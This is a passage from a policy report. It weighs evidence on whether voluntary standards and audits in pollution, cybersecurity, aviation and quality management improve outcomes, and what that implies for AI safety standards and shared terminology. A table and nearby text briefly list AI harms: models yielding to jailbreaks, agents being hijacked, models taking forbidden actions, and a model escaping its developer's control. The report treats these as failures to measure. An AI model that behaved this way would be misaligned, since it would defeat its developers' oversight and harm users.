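A second study looked at emissions, since a plant can obey the law without polluting less. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones in a sample of over 3,000 plants, after allowing for each plant's history and its decision to certify. Together, the two studies are the best evidence that a voluntary management-system standard can change what companies do.

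Researchers disagree about how often adopting ISO 14001 improves a firm's environmental performance. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) lists 18 earlier studies, 12 of which found an improvement. This count probably overstates how often the standard helps. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) points out that in two of the favourable studies, the managers who rated the results were probably the same people who had decided to adopt the standard.

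Research on the American government's own voluntary programmes is also mixed, according to the EPA (2016). An early study of one programme, 33/50, found that participants cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did, but later studies found little sign that the programme caused the cuts.

### Whether the worst performers improved

The worst offenders mostly stayed away from ISO 14001. In Potoski and Prakash's model, a plant that had broken air pollution rules about half the time in 1995 and 1996 had a 1.8% chance of getting a certificate. The chance was about 1% both for a plant that had always broken them and for one that never had. Perhaps the worst plants cared little about their reputation, or would have had to spend too much to qualify.

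Among plants that got a certificate, those with poor records may have gained slightly more. The estimated benefit was 7.7 percentage points for all plants and 6.5 for those with perfect records. But the standard error of the 7.7-point estimate is 3.4 points, so the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Responsible Care had the opposite problem, since it attracted heavy polluters but did little to change them. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership had a less harmful effect on dirtier plants. They suggest that these plants may have picked up useful methods from other members, while cleaner plants relaxed. Only about 1% of the results for members' plants showed a clear reduction in pollution relative to output, which they approximated by the number of employees.

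King and Lenox found that poor performers improved faster than good ones, whether or not they were members. Some of the improvement was probably luck, because a plant that has a large spill one year will usually look better the next. The same could happen with AI companies. If the lab with the worst score in one year's safety tests adopts a standard and scores better the next year, an assessor should compare it with labs that scored just as badly and didn't adopt the standard.

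Nemati and colleagues asked whether the benefit of ISO 14001 depends on how much a plant pollutes. They reasoned that the cleanest plants have little left to cut, while some of the dirtiest may get a certificate only to relieve public pressure. Using 2013 data on American makers of transport equipment, they found that certification might help large firms reduce pollution on their own sites, but they didn't find the same benefit for small firms or for waste that companies send elsewhere.

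In the study's data, the heaviest polluters tend to be the largest plants, so it can't show whether plants that are dirty for their size improved. It also covers only one year, so it has no data on the plants before they were certified. But the result for small firms is a reason to doubt that a management-system standard will improve small AI labs, which have fewer people to run the system.

### Whether auditing made the difference

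Potoski and Prakash think outside audits help explain why ISO 14001 seemed to work when Responsible Care did not. Their interviews with plant managers and regulators suggested that audits discouraged companies from shirking, while the management system helped those that had broken rules out of ignorance. But the certified plants had both a management system and an audit, so the study can't separate their effects.

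Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements?*, compared three groups of factories using a 2003 survey of managers at 4,187 factories in seven countries. The first group had a certified system. The second had a complete system without a certificate, meaning a written policy, targets, staff training and internal audits. The third had only some of those parts. All three groups tended to report improvements, but factories with certified systems reported them in more of the areas surveyed, which included water, waste and air pollution.

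Outside audits may therefore add to a standard's benefits, though a company can get some of them without paying for an audit. The certificate cost an extra $29 to $88 per employee. The evidence is fairly weak because managers judged their own factories' progress, and those who had paid for a certificate had a reason to think it had worked. Only about a quarter of the managers who received the survey completed it.

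Responsible Care provides a better test because it introduced compulsory audits partway through its history. In 1996 the association began offering voluntary reviews by other companies, but these reviews didn't check emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002, when the association was overhauling the code, its vice president for Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle that the programme was taking Lenox's research and other criticism seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Compulsory audits by independent firms began in 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007.

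Researchers could then compare how much members changed after 2005 with how much non-members changed over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or a new law. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019, published version) used it on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

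In the draft of the emissions study, member plants and other plants improved at about the same percentage rate after the audits began. Member plants cut their emissions by about 58,000 pounds more, but they had started with higher emissions, so a simple comparison of the cuts could mislead readers. The draft also contained hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed several years to work.

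King himself is more positive. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry responded to his research with Lenox by adding outside verification and a way to discipline members. He says these changes seem to have helped, citing a finding that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That research came out in 2005, the year the compulsory audits began, so it can't show what the audits achieved. The two later studies are better evidence of that.

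These findings don't prove that auditing is useless. By 2002 the law required 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, so the audits had less to add. The draft on emissions also excluded plants that joined or left the programme. If the threat of an audit drove careless companies to leave, the certificate would have become a better guide for customers even if no plant changed its practices.

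The auditors also checked management systems, as auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 do, and a plant could have a good system and still have high emissions. Auditing would probably matter more if the standard required a result that auditors could measure and if failing had serious consequences.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know what companies are doing. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. An AI certifier can withhold a certificate, but that is a much smaller threat than a shutdown if the lab's customers don't ask for certification.

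The chemical industry's failures became known because the law required companies to report their emissions whether or not they had joined the programme. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public record that covers small labs and deployers, so a standard could fail among them without anyone noticing. Drafters could reduce that risk by requiring companies to publish a result that outsiders can check and compare from year to year, such as how often a model's safeguards fail in a specified test.

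## The record in cybersecurity, aviation and workplace safety

Standards that prevent computer break-ins, plane crashes and workplace injuries should meet less resistance than pollution standards, because these events also harm the company itself, while pollution mostly harms people outside the factory. This section covers a British security scheme, an international security standard, an audit of airlines, and the quality standard ISO 9001. The British government owns the security scheme and a trade association owns the airline audit, so neither is a consensus standard, but both set a floor and check whether organisations meet it.

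### Five basic controls for British organisations

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to protect organisations of any size from common attacks that take little skill. The scheme requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration (such as replacing default passwords), limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, mostly lets a company choose its own controls. At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a company completes a self-assessment, a board member signs it, and an outside body reviews it. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an outsider also tests the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

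Companies need a Cyber Essentials certificate to win central government contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, surveyed 606 current and former users. The most common main reason for first getting certified was that a government contract required it (35%). A third of all the contracts that users had signed in the past year also required certification.

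The number of certificates issued each month grew from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, when about 31,000 organisations held one. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that more than 5 million were eligible, so the scheme had reached fewer than 1% of them. It had certified 31% of private companies with at least 250 staff but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten. Cost may be part of the reason. Getting certified and putting the controls in place cost the smallest companies an average of £1,894, and the largest £31,459.

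Pye Tait asked users how fully they would have put each control in place without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 9.2 for firewalls, 9.1 for malware protection and 8.4 for the other three controls. If accurate, these answers mean that the scheme changed little, but the consultants suspect that users overestimated what they would have done. Some interviews support this suspicion. One large company had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their supported life, and an employee said nobody would have monitored them without Cyber Essentials.

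Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found that it already met about 90% of the basic requirements. When it went on to Cyber Essentials Plus, the outside assessment found faults, which Marl then fixed. The case shows that an outside test can catch faults that a self-assessment misses, but it can't show how often this happens, because Pye Tait chose Marl as a success story.

### The fall in insurance claims

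Certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get free insurance that covers up to £25,000 of losses from a cyberattack. Pye Tait cites a figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), based on 2022 data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later put the difference at 92%, using data from the insurance provider. In a 2024 speech, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited the 92% figure as proof that the scheme improves security.

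The figure is encouraging, but selection bias could account for much of it. Suppose that, without the controls, careful companies have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones have a 5% chance. If only the careful companies get certified and the controls halve their risk, their rate falls to 0.5%. That is 90% below the rate for careless companies, although the controls only halved the risk.

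The way companies get the insurance may widen the gap further. Certified companies get the policy free, while uncertified ones probably have to seek it out and may do so because they expect trouble. Some certified companies told Pye Tait they already had insurance with a higher limit, and they might claim on that instead. To separate these effects from the benefit of the controls, the insurer could compare companies of the same size and trade before and after they got certified.

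Clark also said that organisations that require suppliers to get certified have fewer incidents involving suppliers. Pye Tait found much weaker support for this. Among users who answered a question about it, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, 35% hadn't, and 57% couldn't tell.

### Whether the controls would stop real attacks

Technical studies avoid the problem of who chooses to get certified, because they examine the attacks themselves. In 2015, Such and colleagues checked the five controls against 200 known vulnerabilities, and Pye Tait reports that the controls dealt with 99% of them. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* that the controls fully dealt with 131, or about 66%, so the 99% presumably includes partial protection. A later study of 20 small and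 medium-sized companies found 137 vulnerabilities, of which the controls would have dealt with 69% fully and 29% partly.

Badva and colleagues then studied actual break-ins, using a security company's confidential reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to analyze. For each of the 45, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that combined to cause the breach, and marked where a control would have interrupted it. They found that the five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at the start. Once attackers were inside a network, companies often needed other measures too, such as backups, monitoring and staff training.

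These studies show what the controls can do when a company applies them properly, but they don't test whether certified companies do so. Other research does suggest that the scheme covers the right things. Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed studies of many security measures and found that two were consistently the most effective. Managing the attack surface, meaning the systems and services that an outsider can reach, ranked first, and installing updates quickly ranked second. The scheme's firewall and secure configuration controls help with the attack surface, and a separate control covers updates. The update control is also one of the three that users were least sure they would have put in place fully without the scheme, so the scheme may add most there.

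Raw data on security precautions are biased in the opposite direction from the insurance figures. Companies often spend money on security after a breach, so those with more precautions also tend to have had more attacks. To get round this, Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, applied an instrumental variable to survey data from Israeli companies, as some researchers had done in studying Responsible Care. They knew of no earlier econometric evidence that spending on security makes an incident less likely.

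### What ISO/IEC 27001 certificates show

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, has spread even though no general law requires companies to be certified. The number of certificates rose 21% in a year, from 27,536 in 2015 to 33,290 in 2016, according to *Assessing and Improving Cybersecurity Maturity for SMEs* (2020). Customers often ask for the certificate, and security and privacy laws encourage it because it helps companies show that they comply.

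It is also much harder to get than a Cyber Essentials certificate. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, cite estimates that certification takes 6 to 18 months and costs more than €50,000. An auditor first reads the company's documents and then checks whether its practices meet the standard. The certificate usually lasts three years, with further audits during that time, and may cover anything from one office to a whole corporation.

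Özmen and colleagues found that most earlier research had examined why companies adopt the standard. A few studies had looked at what investors think of it, with mixed results. Two, covering 32 and 25 companies, found no clear benefit to share prices, while a third, covering 111 certification announcements, found that prices rose. Another linked certification to higher profits and productivity. Investors may reward a certificate because they expect fewer breaches, but share prices can't show whether they are right. After two decades of certification, there is still little evidence that the standard prevents breaches.

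Pye Tait's survey gives a less direct but more worrying sign. Of the 53 organisations in it that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but had never held one for Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. That is only about 22 organisations, and some of their certificates may have covered only part of the business. Still, the result suggests that a company can pass an audit of its management system while lacking basic protections. Buyers who ask AI suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 would do well to also ask for a short list of specific controls, such as those in ETSI's security baseline for AI.

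A list like that can also influence companies that never get certified. In Pye Tait's survey, 13% of organisations that had never held a Cyber Essentials certificate had used its guidance to improve their security. In a separate 2023 survey, 20% of businesses said they followed all five controls, far more than the share that held certificates. Some probably did so before the scheme existed, so the survey can't show how many adopted the controls because of the guidance.

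### Airlines that have to pass an audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, runs an audit of how airlines manage operational safety, called IOSA. Airlines outside the association can take it voluntarily, but IATA made passing it a condition of membership, and every eligible member is now on the audit's registry. Members that fail therefore risk losing their membership, a penalty that chemical companies under Responsible Care did not face.

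IATA (2026) reports much lower accident rates for audited airlines. The table combines those rates with IATA's accident counts for 2025. The last column is the accident count divided by the rate.

| Airlines in 2025 | Accidents | Accidents per million flights | Flights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 30 | 0.98 | 30.6 |
| Not audited | 21 | 2.55 | 8.2 |
| IATA members | 21 | 0.72 | 29.2 |
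| Not IATA members | 30 | 3.09 | 9.7 |

Unaudited airlines had 2.6 times as many accidents per flight as audited ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide, even with only 51 accidents. If the unaudited airlines had matched the audited rate, they would have had about 8 accidents that year instead of 21, so the lack of an audit could account for at most about 13 accidents.

The audit probably causes only part of the gap, though IATA treats the gap as evidence of the value of standardised oversight. An airline with modern aircraft, well-trained crews and a strict national regulator is both safer and more likely to pass. IATA's report also names airport infrastructure and environmental factors as key contributors to accidents. An airline that flies into short, poorly equipped runways will have more accidents than one that doesn't, regardless of its audit results.

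Another reason for caution is that the low rate for audited airlines comes from IATA's members, which may differ from other airlines in many ways besides the audit. Subtracting the members from the audited airlines in the table leaves about nine accidents in roughly 1.4 million flights, or around six per million, more than twice the rate for unaudited airlines. It may have been a bad year, since the same subtraction leaves only one accident in 2023 and one in 2024.

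Researchers could run a better test using the membership rule, which required airlines that were already members to pass an audit they hadn't chosen. They could apply the difference-in-differences method that others used to study Responsible Care's compulsory audits.

Such a test would have to use all accidents, not only fatal ones. There was one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, and two crashes caused more than 77% of the deaths in 2025. The most common events are planes running off runways, landing gear problems and damage on the ground. There are enough of these to compare groups of airlines, and many have causes in common with the fatal crashes.

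### A quality standard and workplace injuries

ISO 9001 is a management-system standard for the quality of products and services. Companies usually adopt it because customers ask for it. It isn't meant to prevent injuries, but it might, because a disorganised production line can hurt workers as well as spoil products.

Levine and Toffel (2010) tested this in *Quality Management and Job Quality* by following nearly 1,000 companies in California and comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the surviving companies, adopters' sales, workforces and pay grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but the total cost of their injuries didn't.

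The result on injuries is modest but useful, because critics had worried that a standard full of written procedures might make jobs more repetitive and cause more injuries. Better-organised work may have prevented some minor injuries but few of the severe ones, which cost the most.

Matching makes this comparison fairer than the airline comparison, but it may miss differences in management. A company whose managers expect to grow has more reason to seek a certificate, and the same managers may run a safer workplace. The large difference in survival is also a reason for some caution. A certificate can keep a company in business by winning customers, but part of the difference could come from financially healthier companies choosing to get certified.

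*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* found a similar pattern in 92 countries between 1993 and 2012. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower rate of workplace injuries, so doubling the number of certificates would be associated with a fall of about 2.7%. The link was stronger in countries whose laws gave workers weaker protection, which suggests that voluntary standards may have more effect there. But factories that export more tend to get both certificates and newer machines, so national figures can't show that the certificates made anyone safer.

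### Which AI harms are similar enough

Security controls and airline audits deal with well-understood failures. The same failures recur at many similar organisations, so evaluators can count them and see whether a standard helps. The organisation that has to fix the problem usually suffers if it doesn't. The more of these conditions an AI harm meets, the more an assessor can rely on the record of older standards.

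| AI harm | Known remedy | What an evaluator could count | How well the older evidence applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure deployment, such as an AI agent that can open every customer's file | Restrict access, change default settings and install updates | Break-ins, or faults that testers find | Well |
| Leaked data, such as a chatbot showing one patient's details to another | Separate users' data, limit what the system can retrieve and keep logs | Leaks per 100 deployers each year | Well |
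| Missing safeguards, such as a model that gives in to a common jailbreak | Filters and training that other developers already use | The share of test attacks that succeed | Partly, because attackers adapt and users can remove safeguards from downloadable models |
| Help with making a biological weapon | Incomplete | Test results, but hardly ever the harm itself | Poorly |
| A model escaping its developer's control | No reliable remedy | Warning signs in tests | Poorly |

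Deployers account for many of the top entries in the table. AI systems are computer systems, so Cyber Essentials is a good model for a standard aimed at hospitals, banks and small companies. It has a few specific controls and a low price, and a large buyer requires it. But a scheme that relies on government contracts, as Cyber Essentials does, would miss most small deployers.

A standard's effect is easier to measure when the incidents it targets are common. Suppose 10% of deployers leak customer data each year and a standard halves that. An evaluator who followed about 430 companies that adopted the standard and 430 similar ones that didn't for one year would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Now suppose a lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a standard halves that too. The same test would need about 47,000 years of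 operation in each group, or 4,700 years with ten labs in each. The accident record therefore wouldn't show whether a standard for preventing catastrophes works.

A partial solution, borrowed from aviation, is to count smaller failures that share causes with disasters. AI developers could count how often outsiders hijack an agent, or how often a model takes an action its user had forbidden. These counts would help if serious accidents have the same causes, but they would help much less with a danger that first appears in a more capable model, because counts from earlier models would not include it.

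Deliberate misuse raises a further problem, because people who want to cause harm can choose which model to use. If 19 out of 20 developers stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, a criminal can still use the twentieth, so a standard against misuse has to reach nearly every developer whose model is capable enough to help. Partial adoption is more useful against data leaks, because each hospital group that stops its chatbot from leaking records protects its own patients, whatever other groups do. An assessor can therefore judge a standard against leaks by how many organisations improve.

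## What a shared vocabulary adds

Counting failures across companies only works if the companies count the same things. Supporters therefore argue that standards also help developers, auditors, buyers and regulators use terms in the same way. A company can adopt common terms without changing how it builds or tests anything, so this benefit needs its own assessment.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shows how much the terms now differ. It compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. It uses the 2025 versions of the frameworks, some of which the companies have since revised, and notes that companies may define more internally than they publish.

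### Risk, threshold and acceptable risk

The standards define risk in two ways. ISO's general vocabulary, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management — Vocabulary* (2022), defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, tells standards committees how to write about safety and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a lab's objective is to release a model before its rivals, a delay is a risk under the general definition but not under Guide 51's, because it doesn't injure anyone or damage anything.

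Most of the frameworks don't define risk. OpenAI's refers to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's wording implies the same idea. The choice of baseline can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose five companies in turn release models that each add one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and each company uses the previous release as its baseline. All five can report a marginal risk of one point, although the attacker's chance has risen by five points.

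"Threshold" has no entry in ISO's vocabulary. The nearest term is "risk criteria", the terms of reference a company uses to judge how significant a risk is. Older industries often express these criteria as numbers. In aviation, for example, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. In the AI frameworks, a threshold is usually a level of capability, described in words, at which the company must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found little explanation of how these levels relate to the likelihood or severity of harm. They also couldn't tell whether the same tier represents the same amount of risk in two different fields, such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

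The wording can also be too vague to apply consistently. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's original framework. Observers could reasonably interpret it in different ways.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. The standards agree on this definition but differ on who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO's general vocabulary refers to the readiness of an organisation or another interested party to bear it, while Guide 51 refers to what people accept "based on the current values of society". Only some of the frameworks mention residual risk. Meta assesses it before deciding whether to release a model. Microsoft considers whether the model's benefits outweigh it, but under Guide 51 the company's own view of that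 balance wouldn't be enough.

Even "evaluation" has two meanings. In the standards, risk evaluation means comparing the results of an analysis with the criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable. AI developers use the word for a test of what a model can do. If a contract calls for a "risk evaluation" before release, the buyer may expect a decision but receive a test score.

### The AI terminology standard

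The main terminology standard for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The 60-page document is free, so cost needn't stop a small lab or a hospital from using it. It defines terms such as "AI system", describes the stages of a system's life, and names organisations' roles, including provider, producer and customer.

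ISO and IEC published the standard in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and it doesn't define many of the terms people now use most. ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI adds 17 definitions, including "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt". It defines a foundation model as one that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks. The amendment was under way by April 2024, when the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), supported making the amendment free as well. National bodies finished voting on the draft in November 2025, and a European listing gives March 2027 as the publication date. ISO/IEC started work on a second amendment before that vote closed.

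None of the 17 definitions covers dangerous capabilities, capability thresholds or marginal risk. The amendment will help people describe generative AI products but won't help them much in comparing what developers report about the worst dangers.

The standard has cleared up some older confusion. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page made for the same committee, collects the definitions in ISO/IEC's AI documents and marks the early ones now deprecated. One report had defined autonomy as the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention. ISO/IEC 22989 reserves the word for a system that can change its own goal or intended use without outside control. An AI agent that writes software unaided for a day is autonomous under the old definition but not necessarily under the new one. Whether a law requiring human supervision of "autonomous" systems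 covered that agent would depend on which definition the law used.

### Two models that are both "below threshold"

Suppose two developers each report that a new model is below their threshold for biological misuse. Both gave beginners the same planning exercise, and both set the threshold at an illustrative rise of 15 percentage points in the share who succeed.

Developer A tested its model without safety filters and compared it with a search engine. The share of beginners who succeeded rose 12 points, from 10% with the search engine alone to 22% with A's model. Developer B tested its model with safety filters on and compared it with an older model already on the market. The share who succeeded rose 10 points, from 20% with the older model to 30% with B's model.

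Both claims are true, and B's model looks slightly safer. But B's model produces a 20-point rise when measured against A's search engine, even with its filters on, and that is well over the threshold. The rise could be higher without the filters.

These two developers at least used the same exercise and the same limit. In practice, a buyer or regulator would have to check seven things before comparing such claims.

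| What must match | How two claims can differ | Whether a terminology standard can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Known diseases only, or new ones too | Yes, by defining each category |
| The person the model helps | A beginner or a trained biologist | Yes, by defining each level of skill |
| What the developer tested | The model alone, or the product with its filters and tools | Yes, by giving each a separate name |
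| The baseline | A search engine, the tools of 2021 or the best model now available | Partly: it can define marginal risk so that a claim must name its baseline, but it can't choose one |
| The test | A quiz, a planning exercise or supervised laboratory work | No, this needs a standard for test methods |
| The limit | A rise of 5 points or 15 | No, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable |
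| Unclear results | The developer counts them as below the threshold or above it | No, this needs a rule about the burden of proof |

A terminology standard could therefore settle three of the seven and part of a fourth. It would show the buyer which questions to ask, though the two claims would still not be comparable. If B had to write "marginal risk, relative to the best model on the market, with filters on", the buyer could see why its number was lower than A's.

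Pistillo goes further and proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Developers would then adopt the list in their frameworks. Testing for a specific skill leaves less room for interpretation than asking whether help is "meaningful". But experts would have to agree on which skills are necessary for each danger, which is a scientific question as well as one of wording. He suggests that developers start the list through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, and that the formal standards bodies finish it.

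### Incident reports, contracts and laws

The benefit of common terms is easiest to see in incident reports. Guide 51 distinguishes harm from a hazardous event, which is an event that can cause harm. Suppose two suppliers' triage tools each rank 40 patients too low in a year, and nurses catch all but two of each tool's errors in time. If the first supplier reports harm and the second reports hazardous events, the first records two incidents and the second records 40. Anyone comparing the totals without knowing that the suppliers counted different things would think the first tool was 20 times safer.

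Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, whereas some of the developers' frameworks do. A committee that wanted common terms for AI incidents could start with the developers' procedures.

Shared terms matter even more when several companies build a product together. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, describes how one company may supply the data, another the general model, a third the version adapted to a particular use, and a fourth the service that customers see. Standards specify which tasks belong to each company and what information it will get from the others. Each company can also check its suppliers' work against them. Without standards, he argues, the companies would have to trust one another or a single firm would have to do everything.

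He wants standards to cover five subjects: how well the system must perform, what data went into it, how the developer tested it, how it resists attacks, and how much risk the supplier considers acceptable. He argues that even a system that is right 99.999% of the time will make mistakes at scale, so the supplier has to state a level of risk and the buyer has to decide whether to accept it. He also cites an IEEE standard for automated driving, which lists 23 properties that an inspector can verify in advance and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. With a similar list for AI, a buyer would know which promises it could check before signing and which it would have to monitor afterwards.

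For the hospital group with the triage tool, the most useful terms may be "verification" and "validation". In ISO/IEC 22989, verification confirms that a system meets its specification, and validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The supplier can verify the tool in its own offices, but validating it for a particular hospital means testing it for that hospital's patients. A contract that used both terms as the standard does, and specified who would do each, could secure the local test that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the ETSI security baseline clearly requires. The Appia Foundation's plan to let companies reuse a supplier's evidence also depends on everyone agreeing whether that evidence shows verification or validation.

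Yoo argues from how supply chains work and doesn't measure how much standards improve them. He expects safety to improve as a side effect, because the company that sells the final product bears most of the liability and so wants reliable parts. That pressure, like the pressure from negligence law, is much weaker when a customer uses a model to harm a stranger.

Legislators can also use a standard's definitions instead of inventing their own. CEN-CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged in 2023, which obliged the standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt it too. Regulators also want claims they can compare. According to Pistillo, a draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers to define their risk tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale". Yoo similarly thinks the AI Act's impact assessments are hard to carry out without a standard to measure systems against.

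### What common words can hide

People can agree on a word because it is vague enough to cover their disagreement. The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 describes alignment as ensuring that a system's use and outcomes are "aligned with the values and expectations of humans". This definition repeats the word it is defining and doesn't specify which humans. A company that wants a model to obey its customers and a critic who wants it to refuse some of them could both accept it. A definition avoids this problem if it requires speakers to state the details. For example, two people who use "marginal risk" correctly have to name their baselines, and they will then see that they disagree.

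A committee may also define a concept before anyone understands it well. ISO's general vocabulary lets specialists supplement its terms or replace them with their own, and Guide 51 advises committees to review what counts as tolerable as technology improves. But the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 will arrive nearly five years after the original, so a bad definition could stay in use for years. Roberts and Ziosi recommend a division of labour that would limit the damage. Committees would define stable distinctions, such as that between a model with its safeguards and one without them, and faster groups would name new dangers.

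The most serious objection is that technical language can make weak practice sound rigorous. A lab that gave its model one short quiz could write that "risk evaluation found the residual risk to be within our risk tolerance". In ISO's general vocabulary, that means only that the lab was willing to bear the risk it thought remained, but readers might take it for an independent finding of safety. Guide 51 addresses a similar problem by recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because people may take "safety" as a guarantee that nothing can go wrong.

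The best reply is that precise terms also make a claim easier to challenge. Once a lab says it compared residual risk with its criteria, an auditor can ask to see the criteria, the analysis and the name of the person who accepted the result. This protects the public only where somebody has the right to ask, and a terminology standard doesn't create that right. The standard therefore works best alongside an audit or a legal duty to disclose.

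### Whether the leaders benefit too

The critics' objection that standards reach the leading developers late or not at all is weaker against a shared vocabulary. The frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues found hard to compare include those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and regulators most need to understand the leaders' claims about dangerous capabilities. Restating those claims in common terms would take the leaders little effort and wouldn't require them to adopt anyone else's safety practice. So this benefit doesn't depend on how much of the risk comes from laggards.

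Leaders may still resist. Each company gains when the others use common terms, as with a network standard, but a developer in B's position gains more from keeping its own baseline, which makes it look safer than A. Someone with influence would therefore have to insist on common terms. The EU's AI Office, which receives frameworks from the developers of the most capable models, could ask each developer to state all seven items in the table.

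Even then, clearer claims reduce risk only if someone acts on them. If a regulator learned that B's model exceeded the limit A had set for itself, and could delay the release until B added safeguards, common terms would have helped prevent harm. If nobody had that power, the public would be better informed but would face the same risk.

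## How much of the risk comes from the leading developers

Shared terms can help whether the leading developers or the laggards cause most of the risk, but most of a standard's other benefits depend on which group does. Critics argue that the leaders do, and their argument starts with where new dangers first appear.

### Why new dangers appear first at the leaders

A model's performance depends heavily on how much its developer spends on computing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) express performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money invested, *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

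The improvement has two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described for training data. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more companies can reach it. The performance effect lets a given budget buy better performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before.

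Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost halves every year. A developer with $1 billion can train it now, one with $250 million can in two years, and one with $10 million can in nearly seven. After two years, the first developer can also spend its $1 billion on a model that would have cost $4 billion at the start, and that model may have new dangers.

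Pilz and colleagues think real leaders keep a larger advantage than this, because those leaders have raised their spending faster than other companies and increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. They also warn that a developer that doesn't test thoroughly may not notice a dangerous capability before release.

The rule has exceptions. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small laboratory could therefore be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. But Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

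### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

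Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

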